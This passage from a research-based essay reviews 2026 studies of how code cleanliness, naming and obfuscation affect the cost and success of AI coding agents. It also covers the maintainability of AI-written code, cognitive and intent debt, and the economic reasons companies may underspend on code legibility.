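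Claude Code also made cautious edits. In over 60% of the programs it didn't break, its edits left the CodeHealth score unchanged, usually because it had only renamed variables and tidied the formatting. If agents break few programs of any kind, even a large relative reduction in breakage prevents few failures. In this experiment, it would prevent 14 in every 1,000 refactorings.

All the programs had 60 to 120 lines, so file length can explain less of the result here than in the studies of human programmers. But competition code is unlike business software, and the researchers had removed the comments. CodeHealth was also a weak predictor for any single program. Models built to predict which refactorings would fail did only slightly better than guessing. Borg and Tornhill have a commercial interest in CodeHealth, as they did in their earlier studies.

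They also worked on *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different task. Qwen3-Coder wrote tests for about 25,000 competition programs in Python, Java and C++. The researchers then planted small faults in the programs and counted how many the tests caught. In Java and C++, the tests caught more faults in healthier programs, though the link was weak. In Python, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

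Wirdemann and colleagues also found that the least healthy Java and C++ programs had about 45% more tokens than the healthiest, a gap that length in lines didn't fully explain. It therefore takes more compute for a model just to read the less healthy programs.

### The same application in clean and messy versions

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) is the most direct test of agents on realistic maintenance. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. They built six pairs of applications, each a clean and a messy version of the same Java or Python application. Agents created three of the pairs by making a clean application messy, which they did by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging functions, and the other three by cleaning up a messy one. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but SonarQube found 3 to 53 times as many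 issues in the messy one.

Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, then did 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials in all. The instructions described the desired behaviour without naming any files, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones, which is no real difference. In the clean versions it read 7.1% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

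The savings came mostly from tasks that involved several parts of an application, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens in the clean version. On tasks centred on one very complicated function or class, it read 1.8% more. Two examples from the cleaned-up applications show why. In one, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, so it read 35% fewer tokens. In the other, the clean-up had added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent had more code to look through, so it read 8% more tokens.

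There are reasons to doubt the 7% figure. The clean version was cheaper on 16 of the 27 main tasks and more expensive on 11, and a result at least that favorable to clean code would occur by chance about one time in five. On six simple control tasks, where cleanliness should have made no difference, the agent still read 3.8% more tokens in the clean versions. The most expensive run of a task typically cost 2.5 times as much as the cheapest run of the same task on the same code. Trivedi and Schmitt rely on the average over hundreds of trials, and they acknowledge that they chose the applications and wrote the tasks themselves.

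Wordy comments can cancel what an agent gains from better structure. In one pair, the clean version had about 8,200 more lines of comments, and the agent read 1.2% more tokens there. After the researchers removed redundant comments so that both versions had about the same amount, the agent read 18% fewer tokens in the clean version, partly because the files were shorter. A comment like the one about clause 7 is still worth the few tokens it adds.

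The problems SonarQube flags may also not be the ones that affect models most. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment in which uninformative names cut the accuracy of GPT-4o's code summaries from 87.3% to 58.7%. In another study they cite, nine models rated the readability of Java code. Changing the names affected the ratings most, and fixing SonarQube issues hardly affected them. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) likewise found that standard maintainability scores generally didn't explain how well agents could build on existing code.

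### What agents spend on code review

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, including Borg, used real changes instead of constructed pairs. They collected 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 open-source projects. Four AI reviewers examined each one for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent made the fixes they requested. The researchers repeated this with three models.

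For pull requests of the same size, DeepSeek V4 Flash used 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point of CodeHealth, Qwen3.6 used 4.8% fewer and Claude Sonnet 5 used 3.5% fewer. The models made about as many review comments on healthy code as on unhealthy code, but they needed more turns to do so on unhealthy code.

A typical unhealthy pull request in the sample scored 2.8 and a typical healthy one 9.7. Sonnet 5 used about 22% fewer tokens at the higher score, a difference of 91,000. At the price of $5 per million tokens assumed earlier for reading COBOL, that saves 46 cents per review. The actual saving is smaller because about 90% of what the model read was text it had recently processed, which is billed at a lower rate.

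Once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues controlled for file size, CodeHealth no longer predicted cost for any of the three models. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. The reviewers' reading tool returned at most 500 lines at a time, so reading the median unhealthy file in full took five requests instead of one. The researchers think poor design raises the cost by making files longer, but they admit that their data can't distinguish this from an effect of length unrelated to design. Either way, a company shouldn't expect savings from a clean-up that improves the score without shortening its files.

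### Obfuscated code as an extreme test

Ordinary code varies in many ways at once, but obfuscation lets researchers change one feature without changing what the program does. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Both groups had to predict the exact output of short Python and JavaScript functions.

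The functions came in several versions. Renaming replaces useful names with meaningless ones, as when `amount_due` becomes `f`. Misleading names are worse, as if the invoice function were called `refund_due` and took `days_early` as an input. Control-flow flattening cuts a function into pieces and puts them in a loop, with a variable that decides which piece runs next. Here is an invented example that gives the same results as the invoice function:

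```python
def amount_due(invoice_total, days_overdue):
    step = 2
    while step != 0:
        if step == 1:
            result = invoice_total * (1 + 0.015 * months)
            step = 0
        elif step == 2:
            days = max(0, days_overdue - 14)
            step = 3
        elif step == 3:
            months = days // 30
            step = 1
    return result
```

The pieces run in the order 2, 3, 1, and a reader has to keep track of `step` to discover this. These are the students' scores and those of the two best models:

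| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Flattened control flow | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Flattened, with meaningless names | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Meaningless names did almost no harm in functions this short, but misleading ones lowered both models' accuracy by more than ten points. The students' accuracy barely changed with misleading names. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), which describes the original experiment, reports that such names led people into quick mistakes and that people needed much longer to check and correct their first impression. So a team that wants to help both people and models should probably fix misleading names before meaningless ones.

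Models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the same functions as the students, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For the other models, the correlation was close to zero. But two of the four reasoning models got only about 5% of the answers right, so their correlations are based on very few correct answers.

All these models were small, with at most about eight billion weights, and several dated from 2023 or 2024. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

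### Results from stronger models

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised whole projects from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers use to test agents. They reworded the problem reports, rearranged and rewrote code, and replaced names consistently, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1, then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and the new names lowered them more than any other change.

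Much of that drop probably occurred because the models could rely less on memory. When the researchers showed each model only part of a problem report and none of the code, for at least 65% of the problems it recalled details it could not have worked out from what it was shown. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on problems that appeared after the models' release. The models solved as many as before, but at a higher cost. On the older problems, more than 80% of the additional steps went into exploring the project. Capable agents can evidently work with unhelpful names if they spend more time exploring. For a company's private code, which no model has memorized, the test on new problems is the better guide.

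In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program that simulates forces between points and called the repulsive force `attraction`. In readable code, the model corrected such mistakes. When he obfuscated the program and asked the model to restore it, the model kept the wrong names every time, even when he told it to check them against the mathematics. In 15 of 17 runs, it wrote a correct comment beside a wrong name. Asking for a fresh implementation mostly solved the problem. This is one person's study of two programs, but it shows that an agent can describe code correctly and still leave names that mislead the next reader.

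Security research gives the clearest sign that even recent models depend on how code is written. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol found known flaws less often after standard obfuscation, and even less often after refactorings modelled on ordinary changes from open-source projects. They tested only flaws the model could already find in the original code, which exaggerates both drops but not the difference between them. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reports that models solving security puzzles did well with added code and did poorly only with heavy obfuscation.

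Programmers make many ordinary refactorings to improve their code, so the result for these changes casts doubt on the assumption that what helps people also helps agents. But finding a flaw is a different task from adding a feature, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on everyday maintenance. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues say the question is open for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

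### What an agent's savings are worth

If an agent makes every change to the worked example's billing module for $5 each, and clear code saves 7.5% of that (the middle of Trivedi and Schmitt's range), each change saves 37.5 cents. The yearly weights still sum to 2.67, so saving that much once a year is worth $1.00 over the module's life. The company would need about 8,000 changes a year to recover the $8,000 it spent on making the module legible, compared with 7.5 a year when people made the changes.

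An agent can also do the tidying. If it makes the module equally legible for $50, the company needs about 50 changes a year to break even, which is plausible for a busy module but not for most.

Saving tokens is the smallest of the possible benefits, however. The next table adds two others, one at a time. In the second row, clear code prevents one failed change in every 100, and each failure costs $200 to sort out. In the third, it saves a human reviewer five minutes per change.

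| Saving per change | Changes per year to repay $8,000 | Changes per year to repay $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only, $0.375 | 8,000 | 50 |
| Tokens and fewer failures, $2.375 | 1,260 | 8 |
| Tokens and reviewer's time, $8.71 | 345 | 2 |

Trivedi and Schmitt's equal pass rates don't rule out the second row. With 330 trials on each side, they could easily have missed a real difference of one percentage point in either direction, which would be worth more than five times the tokens they measured. The third row depends on whether anyone reviews the agent's changes.

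People may also keep making some of the changes themselves. If they make one in ten and still save four hours each time, about 75 changes a year repay the full $8,000, with almost all the savings coming from the changes people make.

The $50 doesn't include the risk that the clean-up breaks the program. Sonnet 4.5 broke 16% of the less healthy programs in Borg's experiment, and even the cautious Claude Code broke 5%. If somebody spends an hour checking the agent's work, the price rises to $150 and the break-even point on tokens alone rises to 150 changes a year. The agent may also be unable to restore information the code has lost. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to recover the original names in obfuscated Java programs. At best, the models got 16.4% exactly right, though some of the other guesses were reasonable, such as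 `getResource` for `getURL`. They did worse in longer functions, which often most need better names.

It would be expensive for a company to measure the token saving on its own code, because the cost of a task varies so much from run to run. With the variation that Trivedi and Schmitt saw, the company would need about 250 runs on each version of the code to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5% difference. At $5 a run, the test would cost about $2,500, or 50 times as much as the clean-up.

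## Whether code written by AI costs more to maintain

Coding agents now write much of the code that people and other agents later have to change. This could raise maintenance costs in two ways. The code may be worse than what a person would have written, or it may be sound but nobody understands it, because nobody had to work it out to write it. A tool that scores code may detect poor code, but not whether the owners understand it.

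### A trial with new developers

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find AI-assisted code harder to extend. The study had 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers. First, 76 of them added a feature to a Java web application, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. The other 75 were each randomly assigned one of the finished versions and extended it without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). Average CodeHealth scores were almost identical afterwards, at 8.49 and 8.44.

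The trial was too small to rule out a moderate increase in maintenance time. Changes to code written by habitual AI users could plausibly have taken anywhere from 45% less time to 33% more. On a ten-hour change, 33% is 3.3 hours, close to the four hours that legibility saves in the worked example. Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase finished, so the times leave out anyone who gave up because the code was confusing.

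The trial took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Few had AI do most of the work. One who did added 10,788 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. About 90% of the 10,788 lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the result had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase. A company that relied on the score alone wouldn't notice how much more code it had to maintain.

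### Agents building on agents' code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* compares how well an agent maintains code written by people and code written by an agent. The researchers took 1,377 real software problems, each with the project's code, its developers' fix and a set of tests. They emptied the functions that needed changing, leaving only the names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed every test the human code had passed and still had the problem to be solved. The agent then tried to solve that problem twice, once starting from the human code and once from the rewrite.

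These are the results for the 406 problems that all four models could attempt:

| Model | Solved from human code | Solved from agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |

Overall, the success rate fell from 51% to 46% when the agent started from agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of problems that involve long changes to several files. The problems came from four sets, which makes 16 combinations of model and set. In four of these combinations, the agent did as well or better with agent code, but two of those gains came from a single problem each. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 points for bug fixing.

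Part of the explanation seems to be behaviour that the tests didn't cover. This invented example shows how that could happen:

```python
# Human version
def grace_days(customer):
    return GRACE_DAYS[customer]         # unknown customer: error

# Agent's rewrite
def grace_days(customer):
    return GRACE_DAYS.get(customer, 0)  # unknown customer: 0 days
```

Both versions pass any test that uses known customers. Suppose the next task is to alert the billing team when a customer has no grace period on record. An agent might write code that sends the alert when the error occurs. This works with the human version, but the rewrite never raises the error, so the billing team gets no alert and the customer pays interest from the first day.

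The researchers looked at problems that an agent solved from only one of the two starting points. The odds that the agent had succeeded from the human version were 1.83 times as high if the rewrite had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors. Four standard measures of the rewritten code, two of complexity and two of length, did not predict which starting point led to success. Agents were also more likely to fail when they added more code in the second step than they had when starting from the human version, but a company can't measure that in advance.

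A language model that reviewed the failures attributed only 20.6% of them to changed behaviour, and the researchers found no cause for most of the others. The comparison may also favour human code. Developers wrote the tests for their own version, so a rewrite can fail because it does something reasonable but different. The projects are also public, and Chen and colleagues found that models remember details of such problems, which would help them more with the original code than with a rewrite.

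The result shows that the usual metrics miss part of legibility. Both versions of `grace_days` are one line long and equally easy to read, so a complexity score can't separate them. But they differ in what a later change will do, which is also part of legibility. Metrics can still help find a tangled 2,000-line file, where differences in complexity are much larger than they usually are between two versions of the same function. A company that accepts agents' code whenever it scores well should also test how the code handles missing, invalid and unexpected inputs.

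### Why warnings in AI code are not costs

In two studies of open-source projects, changes written by AI agents did not generally fail more often than changes written by people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, and checked how often maintainers reverted (undid) an accepted change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too close to the human rate to tell apart. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely.

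However, people choose which jobs to give an agent and may keep the hard ones for themselves. The pull requests in Kraishan's study also date from July 2025 or earlier.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static analysis before and after 302,579 commits by AI assistants. They found that 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The rate ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. They didn't compare these commits with human ones, so the figures can't show that AI code is worse than human code. The assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

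A count of issues is a poor measure of maintenance cost because every issue counts as one, however serious it is. In one project, Claude left an unused variable, which a maintainer deleted the next day. In another, Devin used an undefined variable, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix the error.

Almost 90% of the issues were code smells, many of them trivial. The Serbian students in Lenarduzzi and colleagues' experiment needed about two and a half minutes to fix each SonarQube violation. At that rate, removing all 105,364 surviving issues would take about 4,400 hours, or 42 minutes per project. This estimate leaves out the extra work the issues cause if they stay in the code. For the most common smell, exception handling that catches every kind of error, that work could take much longer than the fix, because such code can hide a serious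 fault for months.

Duplicated code has a clearer effect on maintenance. If a program contains five copies of the rule for late invoices, extending the grace period takes five edits, and missing one means billing some customers wrongly. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear, a code-analytics company, found 81% more duplication in 2026 than before AI tools spread. GitClear also found that changes updating or removing code untouched for a year fell by 74%. But it compared time periods rather than AI-written and human-written code, and AI had assisted with only a quarter of the commits.

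The volume of AI code may matter more than any particular smell. *AI-Generated Smells* (2026) found that more capable models wrote more bloated code, and that code volume predicted structural problems almost perfectly. That correlation alone proves little, because more code naturally contains more smells, but the longest of the four systems in Sjøberg's study also took the most time to change.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

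Even sound code can be expensive to maintain if the people responsible for it don't understand it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code, as when a programmer names the invoice function `f`. Cognitive debt is in the team, which lacks the shared understanding it needs to change the system safely. Intent debt is in the records, which lack the system's goals, its limits or the reasons for decisions.

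Suppose an agent writes the longer invoice function but leaves out the comment about clause 7. The names are clear, so there is little technical debt. If nobody on the team knows which other programs use the result, the team has cognitive debt. If nobody has recorded why the function drops part of a month, the team also has intent debt.

Cognitive debt resembles the loss of what Naur called a program's theory, but Naur described that loss as happening when a team broke up. When agents write the code, a team may never have had the theory, even if all its members are still there. Storey describes a student team that got stuck in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain the design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The code may also have been messy, so the story doesn't show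 how much of the trouble came from the code and how much from the students' lack of understanding.

The debts also differ in how easily a team can reduce them. People can regain their understanding by explaining the code to one another or by having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way, but they may never recover a reason that nobody recorded. Storey warns against leaving the explanations to AI, because a team can then have many documents and still not understand its system. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that guides people through the needs, decisions, code and tests behind a system. AI suggests stops on the tour, but people choose them and check the connections.

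Some practitioners think this effort is unnecessary. Managers have always relied on work they don't understand in detail, and a team may be able to reconstruct whatever it needs later. Storey leaves open how much cognitive debt is acceptable.

### How well people understand code they delegate

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers each write one small Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both programs, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and without warning asked the participant to find them.

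| Program | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

On average, using the chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds of fault-finding. At that rate, a participant would have to go back to the program about 20 times before losing the time saved. But participants who used the chatbot also missed eight or nine more faults in every hundred, and one missed fault can waste far more than ten minutes. Those who copied more of the chatbot's code understood it less well. One said they considered the work done once the tests passed and left any problems for later.

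The benefit of writing the code without a chatbot may not last. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot-assisted code. They were tested in the same session, and much of that memory would probably fade within months.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting with more complete games. After the researchers adjusted for that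 head start, the students who had used the agent did worse.

An employer might still prefer the agent, because its users ended up with slightly better games in less time. Some of the questions were also about which function names appeared in a file, and a maintainer could look those up. Other experiments had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one in which developers who learned a new library with AI scored lower on a quiz, and another in which AI made no major difference to understanding. All these programs were small and new, so we can't tell from these experiments what happens to a team that delegates most of its code for years.

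### What understanding is worth when agents do the work

If agents maintain the code, cognitive debt costs money mainly when a person has to step in. Suppose reading an agent-written module carefully takes five extra hours, and someone who hasn't read it would need 20 hours to learn it in an emergency. At the worked example's survival and discount rates, the careful reading is worth the time if the chance of such an emergency is above about 9% a year. If the reader will have forgotten half of the module by the time of the emergency, that threshold rises to about 19%.

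Avoiding intent debt takes much less time than reading code carefully. If recording the reason for a decision takes ten minutes, and working without it would add ten hours, the record is worth making even if the chance of needing it in a given year is only 0.6%. A company that leaves most maintenance to agents should therefore save careful reading for the modules where people are likely to have to take over or where a mistake would do serious damage.

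## Why organizations may spend too little on legibility

If clearer code saved money, companies that watch their costs should already be paying for it. A company that neglected it would have higher costs than its rivals and would eventually lose customers to them. On this view, low spending on legibility is evidence that spending more wouldn't pay for itself.

The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that companies can tell which spending pays for itself, that the people who set budgets gain when the company does, and that the company bears the cost of its own confusing code.

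### How much companies spend

It isn't clear that companies spend little on legibility. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) reports that most organizations put less than 20% of their technology budget into paying down technical debt, but that could mean 19%, which would be a lot, or nothing. Developers also told the researchers that they often "sneak in" cleanup during maintenance because leaders rarely approve time for it, so budgets understate the work.

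*Technical Debt tracking* (Martini, Besker and Bosch, 2018) surveyed 226 people in 15 large organizations, who estimated that managing technical debt took 25% of development time. The question listed problems such as poor tests and complex designs, so some answers may include time lost to debt as well as time spent removing it. Only 26% of respondents used a tool to track debt, and 7.2% tracked it methodically.

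*Measure It?*, by Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, found much the same at three large organizations in 2015. About 65% of respondents had no standard way of managing technical debt, and 66% never repaid it or did so only when it blocked their work. People who worry about debt were probably more likely to answer, which could bias these figures either way.

Most of these organizations therefore can't have worked out the most profitable amount to spend. That weakens the market objection, but it doesn't show that they spend too little, since a company that doesn't measure debt could also spend too much on cleanup.

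### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation for low spending | Who loses | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More legibility doesn't pay | Nobody | Companies that spend more do no better |
| People prefer early rewards | The company | People demand much larger savings if they have to wait |
| Managers move on | The company | Managers spend less as their departure approaches |
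| Nobody sees the benefits | The company | Spending rises when managers see figures |
| Other people bear the damage | Customers and other users | Spending rises when the company has to pay for the damage |
| Companies race to market | Possibly all the rivals | Debt is higher where competition is fiercer |

### Preference for early rewards

Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, asked 129 people, mostly software professionals, to imagine managing a project with five working days to spare. They could use the time to build a feature planned for the next round of work, or to add a library with a 60% chance of saving time later in the project. Participants said how many days the library would have to save for them to choose it, for projects lasting from one to ten years.

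If the feature is worth the five days it takes, a patient manager would want to save about 8.3 days whatever the project's length, because a 60% chance of saving 8.3 days is worth five. Most participants wanted more for longer projects. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (2019), the original experiment, found that 33 developers in Greece discounted later savings by about 70% a year at first and about 40% a year at five years, far above ordinary interest rates.

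These rates may not measure impatience, though. Suppose a developer wants ten days of savings for each year of the project: 10 days for one year, 20 for two and 50 for five. The study's formula takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the longer and one-year projects' required savings, then divides it by the extra years. It gives ln(20/10) / 1, or 69%, for the two-year project and ln(50/10) / 4, or 40%, for the five-year one. These almost match the reported rates, so the developers may have been thinking about savings per year. They would still turn down good investments, such as a 60% chance of saving 40 days over five years, but a company might correct that mistake just by showing them the total savings.

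People who had worked in more areas of software, such as testing and project management, discounted later savings less. Years of experience made no difference to how much people discounted. The choices were also hypothetical. Tornhill and Borg go beyond this evidence when they describe companies' neglect of code quality as a discounting bias.

### Managers who leave before the savings arrive

Suppose a cleanup takes 300 hours over three months and then saves 12 hours a month. The manager deciding whether to approve it expects to change jobs in eighteen months.

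| Period | Hours spent | Hours saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's 18 months | 300 | 180 | −120 |
| Five years | 300 | 684 | +384 |

After allowing for the worked example's 10% discount rate and 20% yearly chance that the code goes out of use, the company still gains, but only by about 20 hours. But the manager delivers fewer features, and a successor gets the credit for faster work. The company could reward the improvement if it could measure the state of the code when the manager left, but Google failed to predict engineers' complaints from 117 metrics, which suggests that this is hard.

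Outside contractors face a similar incentive, because they seldom maintain what they build. *Embracing Technical Debt, from a Startup Company Perspective* (Besker, Martini and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 16 people at seven start-ups. Two of the companies had hired consultants to build the first version of their software and later replaced most of it. One company's chairman said the consultants had done what the contract asked "with the lowest possible development effort". But a consultancy that charges by the hour or wants to protect its reputation may instead tidy the code too much. The interviews are only indirect evidence about managers, and a better test would compare what the same managers spend on legibility early and late in a job.

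Few companies use rewards to counter these incentives. *The use of incentives to promote Technical Debt management* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2021) surveyed 258 people and found that 14.3% felt rewarded to some extent for keeping technical debt down and 17.5% felt penalized for failing to. Most respondents worked at seven companies that were trying to reduce debt, so the figures may be lower elsewhere. Rewards are also easy to exploit. One interviewee pointed out that a developer could add a large piece of debt and then collect the reward for removing it.

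### Savings that nobody sees

Suppose a confusing system has a 10% chance of a serious outage each year, and one team spends 100 hours removing the danger. Another team with an identical system does nothing. In nine years out of ten, neither team has an outage, and the careful team has delivered less. Even in the year when the other team has an outage, the careful team's manager sees only that their own system kept running as usual.

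Managers also know less than developers about everyday delays. Besker's team interviewed managers of the developers who had reported wasting 23% of their time. One manager said that a loss of about 25% would be "unacceptable" and that they would act if they had the data. Most of the developers didn't want to report wasted time to their managers regularly, which helps explain why the managers didn't know.

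In a later survey by Besker and colleagues at one company, 91% of 26 managers said they encouraged teams to avoid or remove technical debt, but only 46% of 46 technical staff felt that their managers did. Managers can encourage cleanup without giving teams time away from other work to do it. An engineer interviewed for the first part of the study said colleagues really wanted to fix debt, "but we don't have the funding most of the time".

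Managers sometimes approve spending when they see figures. One engineer whom Ernst and colleagues interviewed described showing managers that a structural problem kept making a system more expensive to maintain, after which they approved the work. We would expect this if organizations spend too little because the costs are hard to see, but it is one engineer's account, and the managers may have approved only the most convincing case.

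### Damage that falls on other people

Suppose a program has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that would cost its maker $1 million and its customers $20 million, and clearer code would halve that chance. The expected savings would be $5,000 a year for the maker and $100,000 for the customers. If making the code clearer costs $50,000 a year, the maker loses money by doing it, even though the maker and customers together would gain.

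Competition doesn't correct underspending on legibility, because a maker that did the extra work would have higher costs. Customers might pay more for a safer program, but they usually can't inspect the code. The problem is worse for shared open-source code, since most of the websites that Heartbleed exposed had paid nothing towards OpenSSL's upkeep.

Anderson and colleagues blame technical debt for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which disrupted health care around the world, and for Southwest Airlines' 2022 breakdown, which affected over 16,900 flights and cost the airline more than $750 million. They don't show that clearer code would have prevented either one. CrowdStrike's customers bore much of the damage, which may have given the company less reason to spend on prevention. This explanation fits Southwest less well, because the airline lost so much money itself. It may have underestimated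 the danger or knowingly taken a risk that turned out badly.

### Racing to market

Two rivals can each have good reason to rush even if both would earn more by taking the time to write clear code. Suppose clear code delays a launch by three months but saves $2 million later. Before those savings, each company earns $10 million if they launch together. If one launches three months earlier, it earns $14 million and the other $4 million.

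| | Rival rushes | Rival writes clear code |
|---|---|---|
| Company rushes | $10 million | $14 million |
| Company writes clear code | $6 million | $12 million |

Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by rushing. Both therefore rush and earn $10 million each, instead of the $12 million each would earn if neither rushed. But their customers get the product three months sooner, so rushing isn't necessarily bad overall. And if Fowler is right that good code speeds up work within weeks, rushing gives a company an advantage only when the product can be finished very quickly.

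*Technical Debt and Firm Performance* (Banker, Liang and Ramasubbu, 2021) studied 26 firms' customer-management systems over 11 years. It found that firms in faster-moving and more competitive industries accumulated more technical debt, as this explanation predicts. According to Temple University's *The impact of technical debt on sales performance* (2021), the debt also reduced sales performance by making the systems less reliable. This counts against the idea that the firms had chosen the most profitable amount of debt, though firms with weak sales may also take more shortcuts. The study counted any shortcut in building or installing the systems as debt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of confusing code.

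Developers also face time pressure inside companies. Developers whom Besker surveyed twice a week said in 24% of their reports that existing technical debt had forced them to add more, though in more than half of those cases they felt forced only "to a very little extent". Those interviewed mostly blamed a lack of time. A senior developer told Anderson and colleagues that unrepaired debt causes emergencies, which leave no time to repair it. A company in this position could keep spending too little on legibility even after the original race was over.

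### When low spending makes sense

The start-ups that Besker and colleagues interviewed had good reasons to accept technical debt. One spent about 10% of what a careful version of its product would have cost, so it would have saved the other 90% if the product had failed. At that ratio, even if a company has to rebuild a successful product from scratch, starting with a rough version is cheaper on average as long as the chance of success is below 90%. A rough version also brings in revenue and feedback sooner, and its makers find it easier to throw away.

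Most of the start-ups later cleaned up their code, often because they were hiring programmers who would have to learn it. Someone at another start-up thought its experienced developers might have over-engineered the product. In these cases, the market objection seems right, and low spending at one stage was sensible. However, the researchers mainly heard from companies that had survived, and technical debt may have helped cause others to fail.

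Jones notes on his blog, Shape of Code, that simple discounting leaves out the risk that one of the parties will cease to exist. Managers can therefore look impatient when they are realistically allowing for the chance that their company will soon close.

### Waiting for cheaper cleanup

Companies have another reason to delay cleanup if they expect AI to reduce the work. Suppose that better agents will halve the work within a year for the 300-hour cleanup that saves 12 hours a month. At a 10% discount rate, 150 hours next year are equivalent to 136 now, so waiting saves 164 hours of cleanup. The company also loses the 144 hours that the cleanup would have saved during that year, so it should wait, but it gains only about 20 hours by doing so.

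Suppose agents halve the cleanup work again the following year. Waiting a second year would save only 82 hours of cleanup and still lose 144 hours, so the company should clean up at the end of the first year. If the work shrinks by only a quarter in the first year, it should clean up immediately. The prospect of less cleanup work can therefore justify a short delay, but a company that keeps putting off the cleanup needs another reason. One may be that agents also reduce the work of later changes, so the cleanup would save less. But however cheap agents become, they can't recover reasons for decisions that nobody recorded.

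Suppliers encourage companies to expect cheaper cleanup. IBM describes AI tools that can refactor entire codebases a little at a time. A developer told Anderson and colleagues that AI could reduce technical debt quickly if someone recorded the system's logic first. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2025 that Morgan Stanley was experimenting with its own tool because ready-made models couldn't yet translate old code well enough. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so companies that postponed this work may have been right to wait.

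### What has changed since AI began writing code

Anderson and colleagues compare using AI-generated code to borrowing at a much higher interest rate. They cite a Google report in which a 25% increase in AI use was associated with better documentation and code review but 7.2% less stable software delivery. Their economic model predicts a brief gain in performance, later outweighed by technical debt unless companies manage that debt. Some of their interviewees' complaints are outdated, such as the claim that AI can't see the rest of a company's code, since agents now search whole projects. They consider AI-generated code safer for new products, which companies usually have to revise heavily anyway.

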